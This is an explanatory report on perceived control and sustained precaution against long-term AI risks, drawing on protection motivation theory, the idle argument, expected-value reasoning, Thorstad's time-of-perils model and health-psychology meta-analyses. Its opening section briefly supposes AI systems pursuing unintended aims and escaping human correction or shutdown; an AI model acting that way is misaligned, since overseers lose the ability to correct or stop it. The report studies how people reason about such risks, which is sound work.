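# Perceived control and lasting precaution against long-term AI risks

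## What does it mean to believe that a risk can be controlled?

Perceived control is a belief about how far someone's actions can change an outcome. When the outcome is a danger, it is also called perceived controllability. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, largely because people who think their actions make no difference tend not to act. Thompson and Schlehofer's *Perceived Control*, a guide on the US National Cancer Institute's website, gives the example of smokers who doubt they have the skills to quit and so are unlikely to try.

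Believing that a risk can be controlled matters for precaution. A precaution is a step that takes money, time or effort before a harm occurs, in order to make the harm less likely or less severe. A smoke alarm is a precaution, and so is a safety test that delays a product's launch. Many precautions do little good unless people repeat them or keep them in place for months or years. Doing so is sustained precaution, as opposed to a single act or a good intention.

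This report concerns two dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first is loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The second is catastrophic misuse, in which people use capable systems to do harm on a very large scale, for instance by designing a pathogen. Both dangers are uncertain and may lie years ahead, and hardly anyone can do much about either on their own. Very little of the research on control beliefs concerns AI. Researchers developed the concepts in clinical psychology and health research, then applied them to floods, climate protest and politics.

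### One flood, several beliefs

The owner of a house on a street that floods could buy a barrier for the front door, made of boards that slot into a frame. The owner would have to fit it each time a flood warning came.

Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out a given action, such as fitting flood boards on time in the dark. The term comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura. *Self-efficacy* (Bandura, 1977) distinguishes it from "outcome expectancy", a person's estimate that a behaviour will lead to certain outcomes. An owner who is sure that the boards keep water out may still not buy them, for fear of fitting them badly. Another owner may be confident of fitting the boards but doubt that they work, having fitted them twice and both times seen water come up through the floor.

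Risk researchers usually call that second belief, that an action would reduce the risk if carried out, response efficacy. It is a central part of protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 to explain how people respond to frightening health messages. According to Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory*, the original version multiplied three beliefs: how bad the threat is, how likely one is to meet it, and how well the recommended response works. A zero on any of them meant no motivation. In 1983 Rogers added self-efficacy, the costs of acting, and the rewards of carrying on as before, and the revised theory let researchers test each belief separately. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, did so with 153 undergraduate smokers. The smokers read bogus educational essays with differing claims about, among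 other things, how much quitting reduces the danger and how able the reader is to control the habit. Such an experiment assumes that the two beliefs can vary independently. Researchers have since applied the theory well beyond health. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *The determinants affecting the intention of urban residents to prepare for flood*, built on it to study city dwellers in China.

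An owner may decide not to buy flood boards for reasons other than doubt about control. The boards may cost too much, or the owner may think that flood defence is the council's job, a judgement that a 2020 extension of the theory calls "ownership appraisal". Newcastle University cautions that the extension has yet to be validated in other settings, but the distinction is useful because people can be confident that a precaution works, and that they could take it, and still think that somebody else should.

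A barrier at one door protects only that house, but neighbours may believe that together they could keep the culvert clear. This is collective efficacy, the belief that a group can achieve its aim by acting together. Anspach and Draguljic (2025) call it group efficacy in *Efficacy and Action*, a study of political messages. Participative efficacy is the narrower belief that one's own contribution makes a difference to what the group achieves. People are more likely to join in when they think their group can succeed, yet a calculating resident who is certain that the neighbours will clear the culvert should stay indoors, since the work will get done anyway. To explain this, the psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues introduced participative efficacy in *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (2013), proposing that people who join in also believe their own contribution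 matters. Three correlational studies supported treating this as a separate belief.

Locus of control is an older and much more general idea. LearnLab's *Locus of Control* reproduces Julian Rotter's 1966 definition. People who believe in internal control think that what happens to them depends on their own behaviour or lasting characteristics. People who believe in external control attribute it to luck, fate, powerful others, or forces too complex to predict. Writers often treat an internal locus as if it were self-efficacy. Bandura objected with the example of a child who cannot grasp arithmetic and believes that marks depend only on skill at it. The child's locus of control is entirely internal, yet the child has every reason to despair. An owner who thinks that only careful preparation saves houses, but who cannot work the boards, is in the same position.

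Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. A fatalist living beside a river expects it to flood the house whether or not anyone puts up flood boards or clears the culvert. A homeowner who feels helpless but thinks engineers could hold the water back is not a fatalist. Fatalism also differs from learned helplessness, which is the passivity people develop after experiencing events that their actions could not change.

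### Whose control, over what, and is it real?

The question "can it be controlled?" may mean any of three things. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, used two distinctions to organise more than 100 control terms: one between the agents, means and ends of control, and another between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Hamann, Wullenkord and colleagues (2024), in *Believing That We Can Change Our World for the Better*, found that studies of climate action and social inequality still named and measured self-efficacy in so many ways that their results were hard to summarise. They recommend specifying which agent, action and aim each belief concerns.

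Someone who believes a risk can be controlled may mean that they could control it themselves, or that their organisation, a government, or anyone at all could. *Internal-External Control and Competent and Innovative Behavior Among Negro College Students* (Gurin, Gurin, Lao and Beattie, 1969) separates how much control people think most members of society have from how much they think they have themselves. Only a few items on Rotter's questionnaire concern the personal belief, so a respondent could score as "internal" by agreeing that people in general shape their lives, while privately believing that they themselves are an exception. It is easy to confuse the two beliefs about AI as well. "AI can be controlled" may mean that its developers could control it, and a person can believe that without believing that anyone outside the company has a say.

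People can also control a risk through others. In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, Bandura (2018) distinguishes acting alone, acting together, and acting by proxy, which means influencing people who have the resources, knowledge and means to get the result one wants. For example, a flood-plain resident who lobbies for an embankment is acting by proxy.

Perceived control can be over an action or an outcome. In *Coaching for a Sustainability Transition*, a study of German student environmental groups, Hamann, Holz and Reese (2021) separate a person's perceived ability to perform a behaviour from the perceived ability to reach an aim, such as changing the university's sustainability policy. Both are called self-efficacy in the literature. *Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence in managing the climate crisis?* labels them behavioural and goal-oriented self-efficacy, and notes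 that some researchers call the latter "response self-efficacy".

People can also reduce their own exposure to a risk without controlling its source. A family can escape a flood by moving uphill, without changing the river. This approach works poorly for AI. People can avoid some of a chatbot's harms by not using it, but that doesn't protect them from a pathogen that a stranger designed with one.

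Perceived control can be higher or lower than marginal influence, which is the change in the probability of harm that an action actually causes. *From who we are to what we are willing to do* summarises self-efficacy theory as holding that beliefs shape people's motivation more than objective circumstances do. Haidt and Rodin saw the same assumption in research on control generally, and argued for a broader and more interdisciplinary view. The assumption is sensible enough for predicting what people will do, but it doesn't show what they should do, because people can be confident in a precaution that fails.

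### Precautions against AI risk, by actor

What counts as a precaution depends on who takes it. The table gives typical examples and what other people must do before each one has much effect.

| Actor | Precautions | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Write to a legislator; vote on the issue; join or fund a campaign; answer a public consultation | Enough other citizens must join in, and officials must respond |
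| Researcher | Test models for dangerous abilities; develop ways to oversee them; hold back hazardous findings; refuse or leave reckless projects | Developers must adopt the methods and act on the results |
| Company | Delay a release; protect a trained model from theft; monitor what its systems do; keep a working way to shut them down | Competitors must not release what the company holds back |
| State | Require tests and incident reports; license the most powerful systems; pay for inspectors; negotiate treaties | Developers must comply, and other states must do something similar |

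Sending a letter is a single act, but monitoring, inspection and protection against theft are sustained precautions, and a company that stops them after a year loses most of the benefit. One person can appear in several rows, since an engineer at an AI company has a vote and may also have a say in what the company tests. Households could also store food and water, which would reduce the harm some disasters do to their members but would not change the probability of a disaster.

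### A letter to a legislator

Suppose a citizen considers writing in support of a law on AI safety. The letter reduces the risk only if four things hold:

1. I can write to a legislator.
2. Letters change votes.
3. The law binds developers.
4. Binding them lowers the risk.

The first link is self-efficacy. People lack it if they do not know who represents them, or if they assume that writing a letter about AI requires technical knowledge. Research on political action has a close equivalent called internal efficacy, the ease with which a person can act in politics. *What motivates people to defend science*, a study of the 2017 March for Science, cites work by Hart and Feldman on climate advocacy that uses this term.

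The second link involves two beliefs. One is that a large number of letters can influence a legislator, which combines collective efficacy with some faith that officials listen. The other is participative efficacy, the belief that this particular letter contributes anything to that influence.

The third link is outside the citizen's control. A legislature may pass a law full of exemptions, the regulator may lack staff, or a developer may move its work abroad. People who doubt this link doubt a government's control over companies. The fourth link is response efficacy on a large scale. Even if developers obey every clause, the risk might stay the same because the law covers the wrong systems, the dangerous system comes from a country outside the law's reach, or nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe.

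Four people who each reject a different link will all say "there is nothing I can do". So will a fatalist, who rejects the fourth link for every possible law and for anything else people might try. These people need different kinds of help, but the remark alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Bandura made this point about giving up in general. People who doubt their own abilities need skills and confidence, while people who expect no response from their surroundings need surroundings that respond. A workshop on writing to legislators would help the first of the four, but a regulator with the power and staff to enforce the law would do more for someone who doubts the third link.

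A little arithmetic shows how the links combine. Let *q* be the amount by which one letter raises the chance that the law passes, *r* the chance that the law, once in force, really binds developers, and *d* the fall in the probability of catastrophe if it does. Along this route the marginal influence of the letter is

*q* × *r* × *d*.

The product leaves out the first link, because that link determines whether there is a letter. With invented figures of one in 100,000 for *q*, one half for *r* and two percentage points for *d*, the letter lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million. The product is zero if any factor is zero and tiny if every factor is small, but in ordinary speech people call both "nothing". The product also covers only letters, and a person who has given up on them may still think that a vote, a donation or a change of job would do some good.

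### Why these risks are a hard case

Bandura named four sources of self-efficacy: one's own successes, watching others succeed, persuasion, and bodily state, such as a racing heart. One's own successes are the strongest source. Bandura's evidence came from adults with a severe fear of snakes. With a therapist's help, one group handled a boa constrictor in ever bolder steps, until they could let it crawl freely in their laps. A second group only watched the therapist do it, and a third had no treatment. Participants marked which of 18 tasks they thought they could perform, and how sure they were. Those who had handled the snake finished with the strongest and most general confidence, followed by those who had watched. In both treated groups, confidence was a good guide to what people then did with other snakes. Judgement and performance agreed on 89% of tasks for the handlers and 86% for the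 watchers.

That setting is about as favourable to control beliefs as any could be, because the snake was in the room, it was fairly safe, and each attempt produced a result within moments. The finding also concerns the ability to perform an action, which is only the first step in controlling a risk from AI.

When a flood barrier works, people can see that the hall is dry. But nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe or knowingly averted one. If a law on AI passes and no catastrophe follows, the law may have prevented one, or none may have been coming, and the letter-writer might wait decades without learning which. *We Need to Change*, a paper on the psychology of ecological transitions, hypothesizes that belief in one's ability to act grows mostly out of direct feedback, while beliefs about changing society may depend more on success stories and visions. The paper does not show this for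 AI, but if the hypothesis is right, most people's views on the last three links will rest on what they have heard from others.

People hear contradictory estimates of long-term AI risks. Engineers can use records of past floods to estimate how often a river will top its banks, but there is no such record for loss of control of AI or catastrophic misuse, and informed people give very different probabilities. This disagreement makes it hard to feel that a precaution has lowered the risk.

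The number of actors also affects whether a risk seems controllable. In the German student groups that Hamann and colleagues studied in 2017 and 2018, members had stronger efficacy beliefs at small universities, which fits the researchers' expectation that a small environment seems easier to change. This is a correlation among environmental volunteers, and a campus differs greatly from an industry. Still, AI is a much larger environment, with rival companies in several countries and governments that do not trust one another. When a legislature votes for an AI law, it has probably heard from thousands of citizens and many lobbyists, so no single letter-writer can tell who influenced the vote.

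## Is precaution still rational when a risk may be beyond control?

On the invented figures above, a letter to a legislator lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in ten million. Whether the letter is worth writing depends on the stakes and on what else the citizen could do with the hour. A very old argument that no precaution is ever worth taking would make such calculations unnecessary.

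### The Idle Argument

Cicero's *De Fato*, a dialogue about fate from 44 BC, gives the argument as advice to a sick person. You are fated either to recover or not to, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the idle argument, since anyone who obeyed it would do nothing. Cicero adds that it works just as well without fate, as long as "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

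The version without fate is more troubling because it seems to need only the logical principle that every statement is either true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Epicurus and (on the usual reading) Aristotle avoided the argument's conclusion by denying that the principle holds for an open future, so "you will recover" is not yet true or false. The sceptic Carneades kept the principle but separated the truth of a statement from the cause of an event. "You will recover" may already be true, but only because you will recover, and the doctor may cause the recovery.

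The Stoic Chrysippus believed that everything is fated, but he still thought that sick people should call doctors. He argued that an outcome can be fated together with the actions that bring it about. If Laius is fated to have a son, he must still sleep with a woman, and if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he will need an opponent. In the same way, the call to the doctor may be as much fated as the recovery. Chrysippus did allow for "simple" outcomes, which happen whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is the day of Socrates's death, but O'Keefe (2024) remarks in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* that this is a poor choice, because the time of Socrates's death depends on what he does.

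Carneades was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, they also settle whether you call the doctor, and nothing is in your power. Philosophers still debate this, but a patient deciding whether to call the doctor only needs to know whether seeing one makes recovery more likely.

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, recalls that the same argument was very popular in London during the bombing. Some people applied it to single bombs: a bomb that was going to kill you "had your number on it", and hiding from any other bomb was a waste of effort. When the siren sounds and a Londoner sets off for the shelter, the fatalist's case for staying in bed runs like this:

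1. Either you will die in this raid or you will not.
2. If you will die, you will die even if you take precautions. If you will not die, you will not die even if you take none.
3. So if you will die, your precautions are useless, and if you will not, they are unnecessary.
4. So there is no point in taking precautions.

Dummett accepts steps 1 and 2, at least on one reading of "if". The mistake is in the move to step 3, from "you will not die even if you take no precautions" to "your precautions make no difference".

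Suppose Ann goes to the shelter, a bomb lands on her bed, and she survives. "If Ann stays at home, she will not die" is true in the weak sense of "if" that step 2 needs, simply because Ann does not die. But in that weak sense "if Ann stays at home, she will die" is true as well, because Ann does not stay at home. The two statements could only conflict if she did. Dummett counts a precaution as effective when you will survive if you take it and die if you don't. Both are true of Ann, so the fact that she will survive cannot show that the shelter was unnecessary. To get that conclusion, the fatalist would need the stronger claim that Ann would have survived had she stayed in bed. That claim does not follow from her survival, and in this case it is false. (Dummett avoids relying on the stronger sense of "if", on the grounds that it is notoriously hard to define.)

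The mistake is easier to see with probabilities. Suppose a person who stays in bed has one chance in 100 of dying in the raid, and a person in the shelter has one chance in 1,000. Each will either die or survive, so step 1 is true of both, but the shelter removes nine-tenths of the danger. Likewise, "Either AI will destroy us or it won't" is true whether or not precautions reduce the risk. Logic alone cannot establish whether a danger is one of Chrysippus's simple outcomes or depends partly on what people do, because that is a question of fact. Refuting the argument may also have little effect on people whose fatalism comes from a mood rather than from reasoning.

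### What a precaution is worth

A precaution is worth taking if its marginal influence times the loss exceeds its cost. Write *p* for the probability of the harm if nobody takes the precaution, *m* for the marginal influence, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost, including time and trouble. Without the precaution the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the expected loss plus the cost is (*p* − *m*) × *L* + *C*. The second figure is smaller whenever

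*m* × *L* > *C*,

and *p* has dropped out.

Suppose a flood would do £200,000 of damage to a house, and some measure lowers the chance of a flood by 0.1 percentage points. If the chance was 5%, the expected loss falls from £10,000 to £9,800. If the chance was 60%, it falls from £120,000 to £119,800. The measure is worth £200 in both cases, so the owner should pay £150 for it but not £250. An owner who faces a 60% risk may well feel that there is no point, since the flood will probably come anyway, but that owner gains exactly as much as the one who faces 5%. (An owner whom a flood would ruin should count the loss as more than the repair bill, but that raises the value of the measure in both cases.)

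The size of a risk can still matter indirectly, through *m*. A barrier that stops one flood in ten takes half a percentage point off a 5% risk and six points off a 60% risk. But a higher risk can also come with a smaller *m*. If the risk from AI is high because nobody knows how to make the most capable systems safe, a law that requires developers to use the best known methods will achieve less than it would if those systems were easier to make safe. So people can't infer *m* from *p* and have to estimate it separately.

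Forecasts of catastrophe make this question harder because they already include guesses about what people will do. A forecaster may put the risk at 60% because no precaution would work, or because precautions would work but governments won't take them. In the second case, people could still have a great deal of control over the risk. Certainty is different because, as Dummett points out, nobody can consistently predict that an event will not happen and also believe that they can bring it about. Someone who is literally certain of catastrophe has already assumed that every precaution will fail or that nobody will take one, so they cannot use the forecast as evidence that precautions are useless.

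Most people who doubt that any precaution works are not certain that none does. Suppose a homeowner is 90% confident that a £150 pump is useless, but thinks that if it works it will cut the chance of a £200,000 flood by one percentage point. A working pump would be worth £2,000, so a 10% chance that it works is worth £200, and the owner should buy it. At 95% confidence, the pump is worth only £100 and the owner should not. The break-even point is 92.5%. Being 90% sure that a precaution won't work divides its expected value by ten, and whether it is still worth taking depends on how large the benefit would be if it did work.

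Doubt about whether a precaution would work also makes it worth finding out. Suppose the owner who is 95% confident that the pump would fail could pay an engineer £20 to say for certain. There is a 5% chance that the engineer would say it works, in which case buying it would gain the owner £2,000 less the £150 price. The engineer's answer is therefore worth £92.50, even though buying the pump without it is a bad deal. The same reasoning supports research into whether methods of controlling AI work, even for people who expect to find that they don't.

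### If later centuries are dangerous too

The size of the loss from human extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, whereas a flooded house costs the same to repair however likely the flood was. This gives pessimists a far better argument than the idle argument. David Thorstad makes it in *High risk, low reward*, which challenges the view that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable.

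Thorstad begins with a simple model taken from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, which counts only if humanity survives that century. Every century also carries the same probability of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first two centuries is (1 − *r*)², the first three (1 − *r*)³, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

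With a 20% risk per century, the whole future is worth just four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity does survive it, the gain is this century's *v* plus the future from then on, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The action is therefore worth

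*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving it is worth half a century of human existence whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

This seems to contradict the flood example, where a cut of 0.1 percentage points was worth the same at 5% as at 60%. In Thorstad's model, a cut of *m* is worth *m* × *v*/*r*, so a cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.02*v* at a risk of 5% and about 0.0017*v* at 60%, which is 12 times less. The same rule applies, but the loss is smaller because a species that faces a 60% risk every century has very little future to lose. If the risk in all later centuries is a separate figure *s*, a cut of *m* now is worth *m* × *v*/*s*, however dangerous the present century is. So pessimism about later centuries lowers the stakes, but someone who thinks only the present century is very dangerous has no reason here to do less.

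Many pessimists believe humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk will fall. Thorstad calculates how that fall would change the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The results below are in centuries of human existence.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
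|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Precaution has very high value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of this year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends and would do better to enjoy the time left.

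Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will be short, or that it will end at all. If technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology may make the future worse. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they give few details of how that would reduce the risk by so much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, rich societies eventually spend enough on safety, but the danger there comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists fear new technology. Other ways of raising the stakes do not help much either. If the risk were 20% per century, a single action that lowered it by a tenth in every century to come would still be worth only five-ninths of a century.

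In a note, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity that could manage every other risk. This is a large omission for decisions about AI, because a central question in the dispute is whether safe advanced AI would make later centuries safer. Readers who answer it differently end up at opposite ends of the table.

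Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is always worth at least about a tenth of a century, or ten years of everything people value, for the whole human race. The figures therefore do not support giving up, even in the bleakest column. But the model does undermine the idea that any reduction in the risk, however small, beats every other good cause. An action that removed one trillionth of the risk would be worth one trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

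### One contribution among millions

Few people can cut the risk by a tenth, and most would say that their own vote or letter changes nothing. Philosophers usually reply that a contribution that almost certainly does nothing may still have a small chance of tipping the result.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) lists the neglect of tiny chances among several mistakes in "moral mathematics". A single vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but the result affects so many people that the chance may be worth taking. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) applies the idea to shopping. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, only one customer in 25 triggers the next order. A customer who cannot tell which one they are has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to be ordered, so the expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered them singly.

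In a 2019 paper on the inefficacy objection, Mark Budolfson argued that this treats the average effect of a purchase as the expected effect of one more. Supply chains contain waste and spare stock, which can absorb small changes in demand before they reach the farm. A shopper may have good reason to think the trigger is far off, in which case the expected effect is much less than one chicken.

Suppose a legislator will switch sides on an AI law after receiving 10,000 letters, and a citizen expects other people to send about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that this citizen's letter tips the legislator is about one in 2,500, which is higher than the one in 10,000 that an equal share of the credit would suggest. If the threshold is 15,000 instead, the chance falls to less than one in 600 million. An equal share would be one in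 15,000, so anyone who used that figure would overestimate the letter's influence by a factor of about 40,000.

Usually, though, nobody knows where the threshold is. If the citizen thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5,000 and 50,000 letters, the chance that one more letter will reach it is about one in 45,000, for any expected number of letters well inside that range. A letter may also only make a yes slightly more likely, since legislators don't switch at a fixed number. Budolfson's criticism is decisive when people know that a result is out of reach or already assured, but it has less force when they are unsure, as most people are about the politics of AI.

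Whether a small chance of preventing a catastrophe justifies the effort also depends on whose lives count. The letter in the earlier example lowers the risk by one in ten million. A writer who counts only their own life, and values it at £5 million, gains safety worth 50p and would do better to spend the hour on something else. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and the writer counts all eight billion people alive today, the letter saves 800 lives in expectation. Both results depend on the same made-up inputs. If the letter were a thousand times less likely to get the law passed, the expected number of lives saved would fall from 800 to 0.8.

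### "Death with Dignity"

Some people who work on AI risk think that failure is almost certain. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum LessWrong. The date and title were partly a joke, but the despair was mostly serious. Yudkowsky thought that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making advanced AI pursue the aims its makers intend. It is hard to keep working when doubling the chance of survival only takes it, in Yudkowsky's words, "from 0% to 0%". Yudkowsky proposed that people aim to help humanity die with more dignity, measured by the log odds of survival.

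The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Moving from 1:9,999 to 2:9,999 therefore adds as much on this scale as moving from 1:1 to 2:1. But the first raises the probability of survival from 0.01% to 0.02%, while the second raises it from 50% to about 67%, an increase some 1,700 times larger. If two improvements are certain and start from the same odds, log odds and probability always rank them the same way. Using log odds does not change which project is better, but it makes progress that seemed negligible feel significant.

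That may be useful for morale, but it doesn't help a person decide whether to continue. A unit of dignity earned at 0.01% counts the same as one earned at 50%, and the scale offers no way to compare dignity with the other things a person could do with ten years. Making that decision requires going back to *m* × *L* and *C*.

The essay also warns against a misuse of expected value. People in a desperate position may say "we are all dead unless my scheme works, so I may as well assume that it does". This resembles the reasoning about the pump, but the pump's owner took the 10% probability into account, while the schemer treats the probability as 100%. The error grows with each assumption of this kind. Someone who makes five independent ones, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of one in 100,000.

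The best-known alternative, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the strategy behind "dying with dignity" but rejects its mood. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player looks for "outs", the few draws that could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. The post recommends the same attitude to AI, arguing that "dying with dignity" makes people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. The evidence it offers is slight, consisting of the writer's own reaction and the case of one leading researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail.

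Commenters raised a more practical objection, that nobody can list the ways an AI catastrophe might not happen as a card player can list outs. People who play to the outs they have thought of may wreck others they never noticed, for instance by trying something extreme that destroys trust between groups who will later need to cooperate. One commenter added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. In the terms used here, *m* can be negative. The objection seems right, and it applies to anyone who acts on long odds, under either slogan.

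### When to stop

Stopping a precaution is rational when continuing it would have almost no effect on the risk. How small the effect must be depends on the size of the possible loss and the burden of the precaution. Good evidence would be a threshold plainly out of reach, or a rival about to release the same system that a company is holding back. A trial that found no measurable effect would also count, provided it could have detected one. A gloomy forecast is much weaker evidence, for the reasons above, and so is a lack of visible results, because a successful precaution against a rare event often produces none.

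It is also rational to stop a precaution that works if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. A researcher with 100 spare hours should ask which use of them would reduce the risk most, and whether they would do more good in another cause. People who fund malaria nets instead of work on AI risk for this reason are not fatalists. People can also give up on one approach and keep working on the risk. Two years after Yudkowsky's essay, for example, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research.

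The rule is least reliable when *m* is tiny and *L* is enormous. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, yet the answer changes a thousandfold depending on which they choose. Thorstad mentions a related worry, which philosophers call fanaticism, that tiny probabilities of astronomical gains end up determining every decision. Some people respond by ignoring chances below a certain size. This policy is defensible for a lone letter-writer, but much less so for a government or a large AI developer, which has far more influence over the risk.

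Sustaining a precaution means deciding again at each renewal whether to continue it. A company that has monitored its AI systems for three years should compare the cost of a fourth year with what that year's monitoring would prevent, ignoring the money already spent. It should also consider the cost of starting again after stopping. If the monitoring team would take two years to rebuild, a company that is unsure whether the work is useful has a reason to keep the team while it finds out.

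## Do people who think they can reduce a threat take more precautions?

Psychologists have studied whether people who believe they can reduce a threat take more precautions than those who don't. Most of their evidence concerns health precautions, such as using condoms, giving up cigarettes or going for a screening test. Unlike writing a letter about an AI law, these are things a person can do alone and get most of the benefit from.

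### How protection motivation theory works

In the 1983 version of Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, a person thinking about a danger makes two judgements, as a smoker might after reading a leaflet about lung cancer.

1. In the threat appraisal, the smoker considers how bad lung cancer is and how likely they are to get it. Against this they set the rewards of carrying on, such as relaxation or company.
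2. In the coping appraisal, the smoker considers whether quitting would lower the risk (response efficacy) and whether they could manage it (self-efficacy). From this they subtract the response costs, such as withdrawal symptoms and weight gain.
3. Together the two appraisals produce a motivation to protect oneself, which researchers nearly always measure as an intention, for example to quit within six months.
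4. The intention leads to action if nothing gets in the way.

The 1983 version adds up the beliefs within each appraisal instead of multiplying them, so the severity of a disease can partly make up for a low chance of catching it. But the effect of each appraisal still depends on the other. A bigger threat should strengthen a smoker's intention to quit if the smoker thinks quitting is both useful and possible. If the smoker has little faith in quitting, it should have no effect or even weaken the intention.

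Response costs explain why people with the same control beliefs can behave differently. Two AI companies might agree that a six-month delay would make a new model safer, and both might be able to afford one. The company that would lose more customers by waiting is still less likely to wait.

### Surveys and experiments

Studies in this field often report results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. With a *d* of 0.3, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 62% of the other group, and with a *d* of 0.8, above about 79%.

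*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* (Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers, 2000) pooled 65 studies covering more than 20 health issues and about 30,000 participants. Every belief in the theory had an effect in the expected direction. Self-efficacy had the largest effect (*d* = 0.88), followed by response efficacy (0.54) and the perceived severity and likelihood of the threat (about 0.4 each).

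In the same year, Milne, Sheeran and Orbell published *Prediction and Intervention in Health-Related Behavior*, a smaller analysis of 27 studies. Intentions correlated at 0.33 with self-efficacy and 0.29 with response efficacy, but only at 0.16 with the perceived likelihood of harm and 0.10 with its perceived severity (correlations run from −1 to 1). Correlations with later behaviour were weaker, at 0.22 for self-efficacy and 0.09 for response efficacy.

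Surveys of household preparation for natural hazards show a similar link. In *Meta-analyses of factors motivating climate change adaptation behaviour* (2019), van Valkengoed and Steg combined 106 studies from 23 countries, many of them about floods and hurricanes. Of the 13 possible motives they compared, the four most closely linked to precautions were self-efficacy, response efficacy, worry and similar feelings, and the belief that other people were taking precautions too. Knowledge of the hazard and past experience of it were less closely linked. Floods resemble AI risk more than smoking does, because they are rare and may lie years ahead, but a household can still protect itself from a flood without anyone's help.

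In all these correlations, the precaution may have produced the belief. An owner who has already fitted flood boards several times will be confident of fitting them, and may also correctly rate the risk of damage as low. So a survey that finds prepared people less worried than unprepared people doesn't show that worry discourages preparation. Researchers have to change people's beliefs to find out how those beliefs affect precautions.

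Sheeran, Maki and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, collected experiments that randomly assigned people to groups and measurably changed their attitudes, social norms or self-efficacy. Many of the 204 tests raised self-efficacy, and in these the treated group had stronger intentions (*d* = 0.51) and was more likely to act on them (*d* = 0.47). Raising self-efficacy affected behaviour somewhat more than changing attitudes (0.38) or social norms (0.36).

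This is the best evidence that people take more health precautions when they feel more able to, but it is less clear that the feeling itself causes the precautions. A course that raises smokers' confidence in quitting usually also teaches them how to quit, and the skills could help even if the confidence did not. Some researchers also suspect that self-efficacy questionnaires partly measure how much people want to act.

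A companion analysis, *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2013), combined experiments that had succeeded in making a risk seem more likely, more serious or more upsetting. The average effect sizes were small, at 0.31 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour. When experiments also raised self-efficacy and response efficacy, the effects were 0.98 for intentions and 0.45 for behaviour.

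The effect of 0.98 is large, but it rests on only seven tests, according to *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022). In eight other tests, where only response efficacy rose along with the risk, the effect was 0.38.

### Which belief matters more?

Surveys suggest that self-efficacy is the more important of the two control beliefs. But in a 2000 meta-analysis of experiments with frightening messages, Witte and Allen found that telling people the recommended action works had almost the same effect as telling them they can do it. In Bigsby and Albarracín's conversion of the results, the effects were 0.34 and 0.35 on intention, and 0.26 and 0.25 on behaviour.

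Bigsby and Albarracín then coded the messages in 84 papers, which gave them 158 comparisons of a frightening message with a milder one or no message. Frightening messages worked better if they stated that the recommended action reduces the danger, with an effect of 0.35 compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Statements about self-efficacy made no difference. The effect was 0.29 with them and 0.31 without them.

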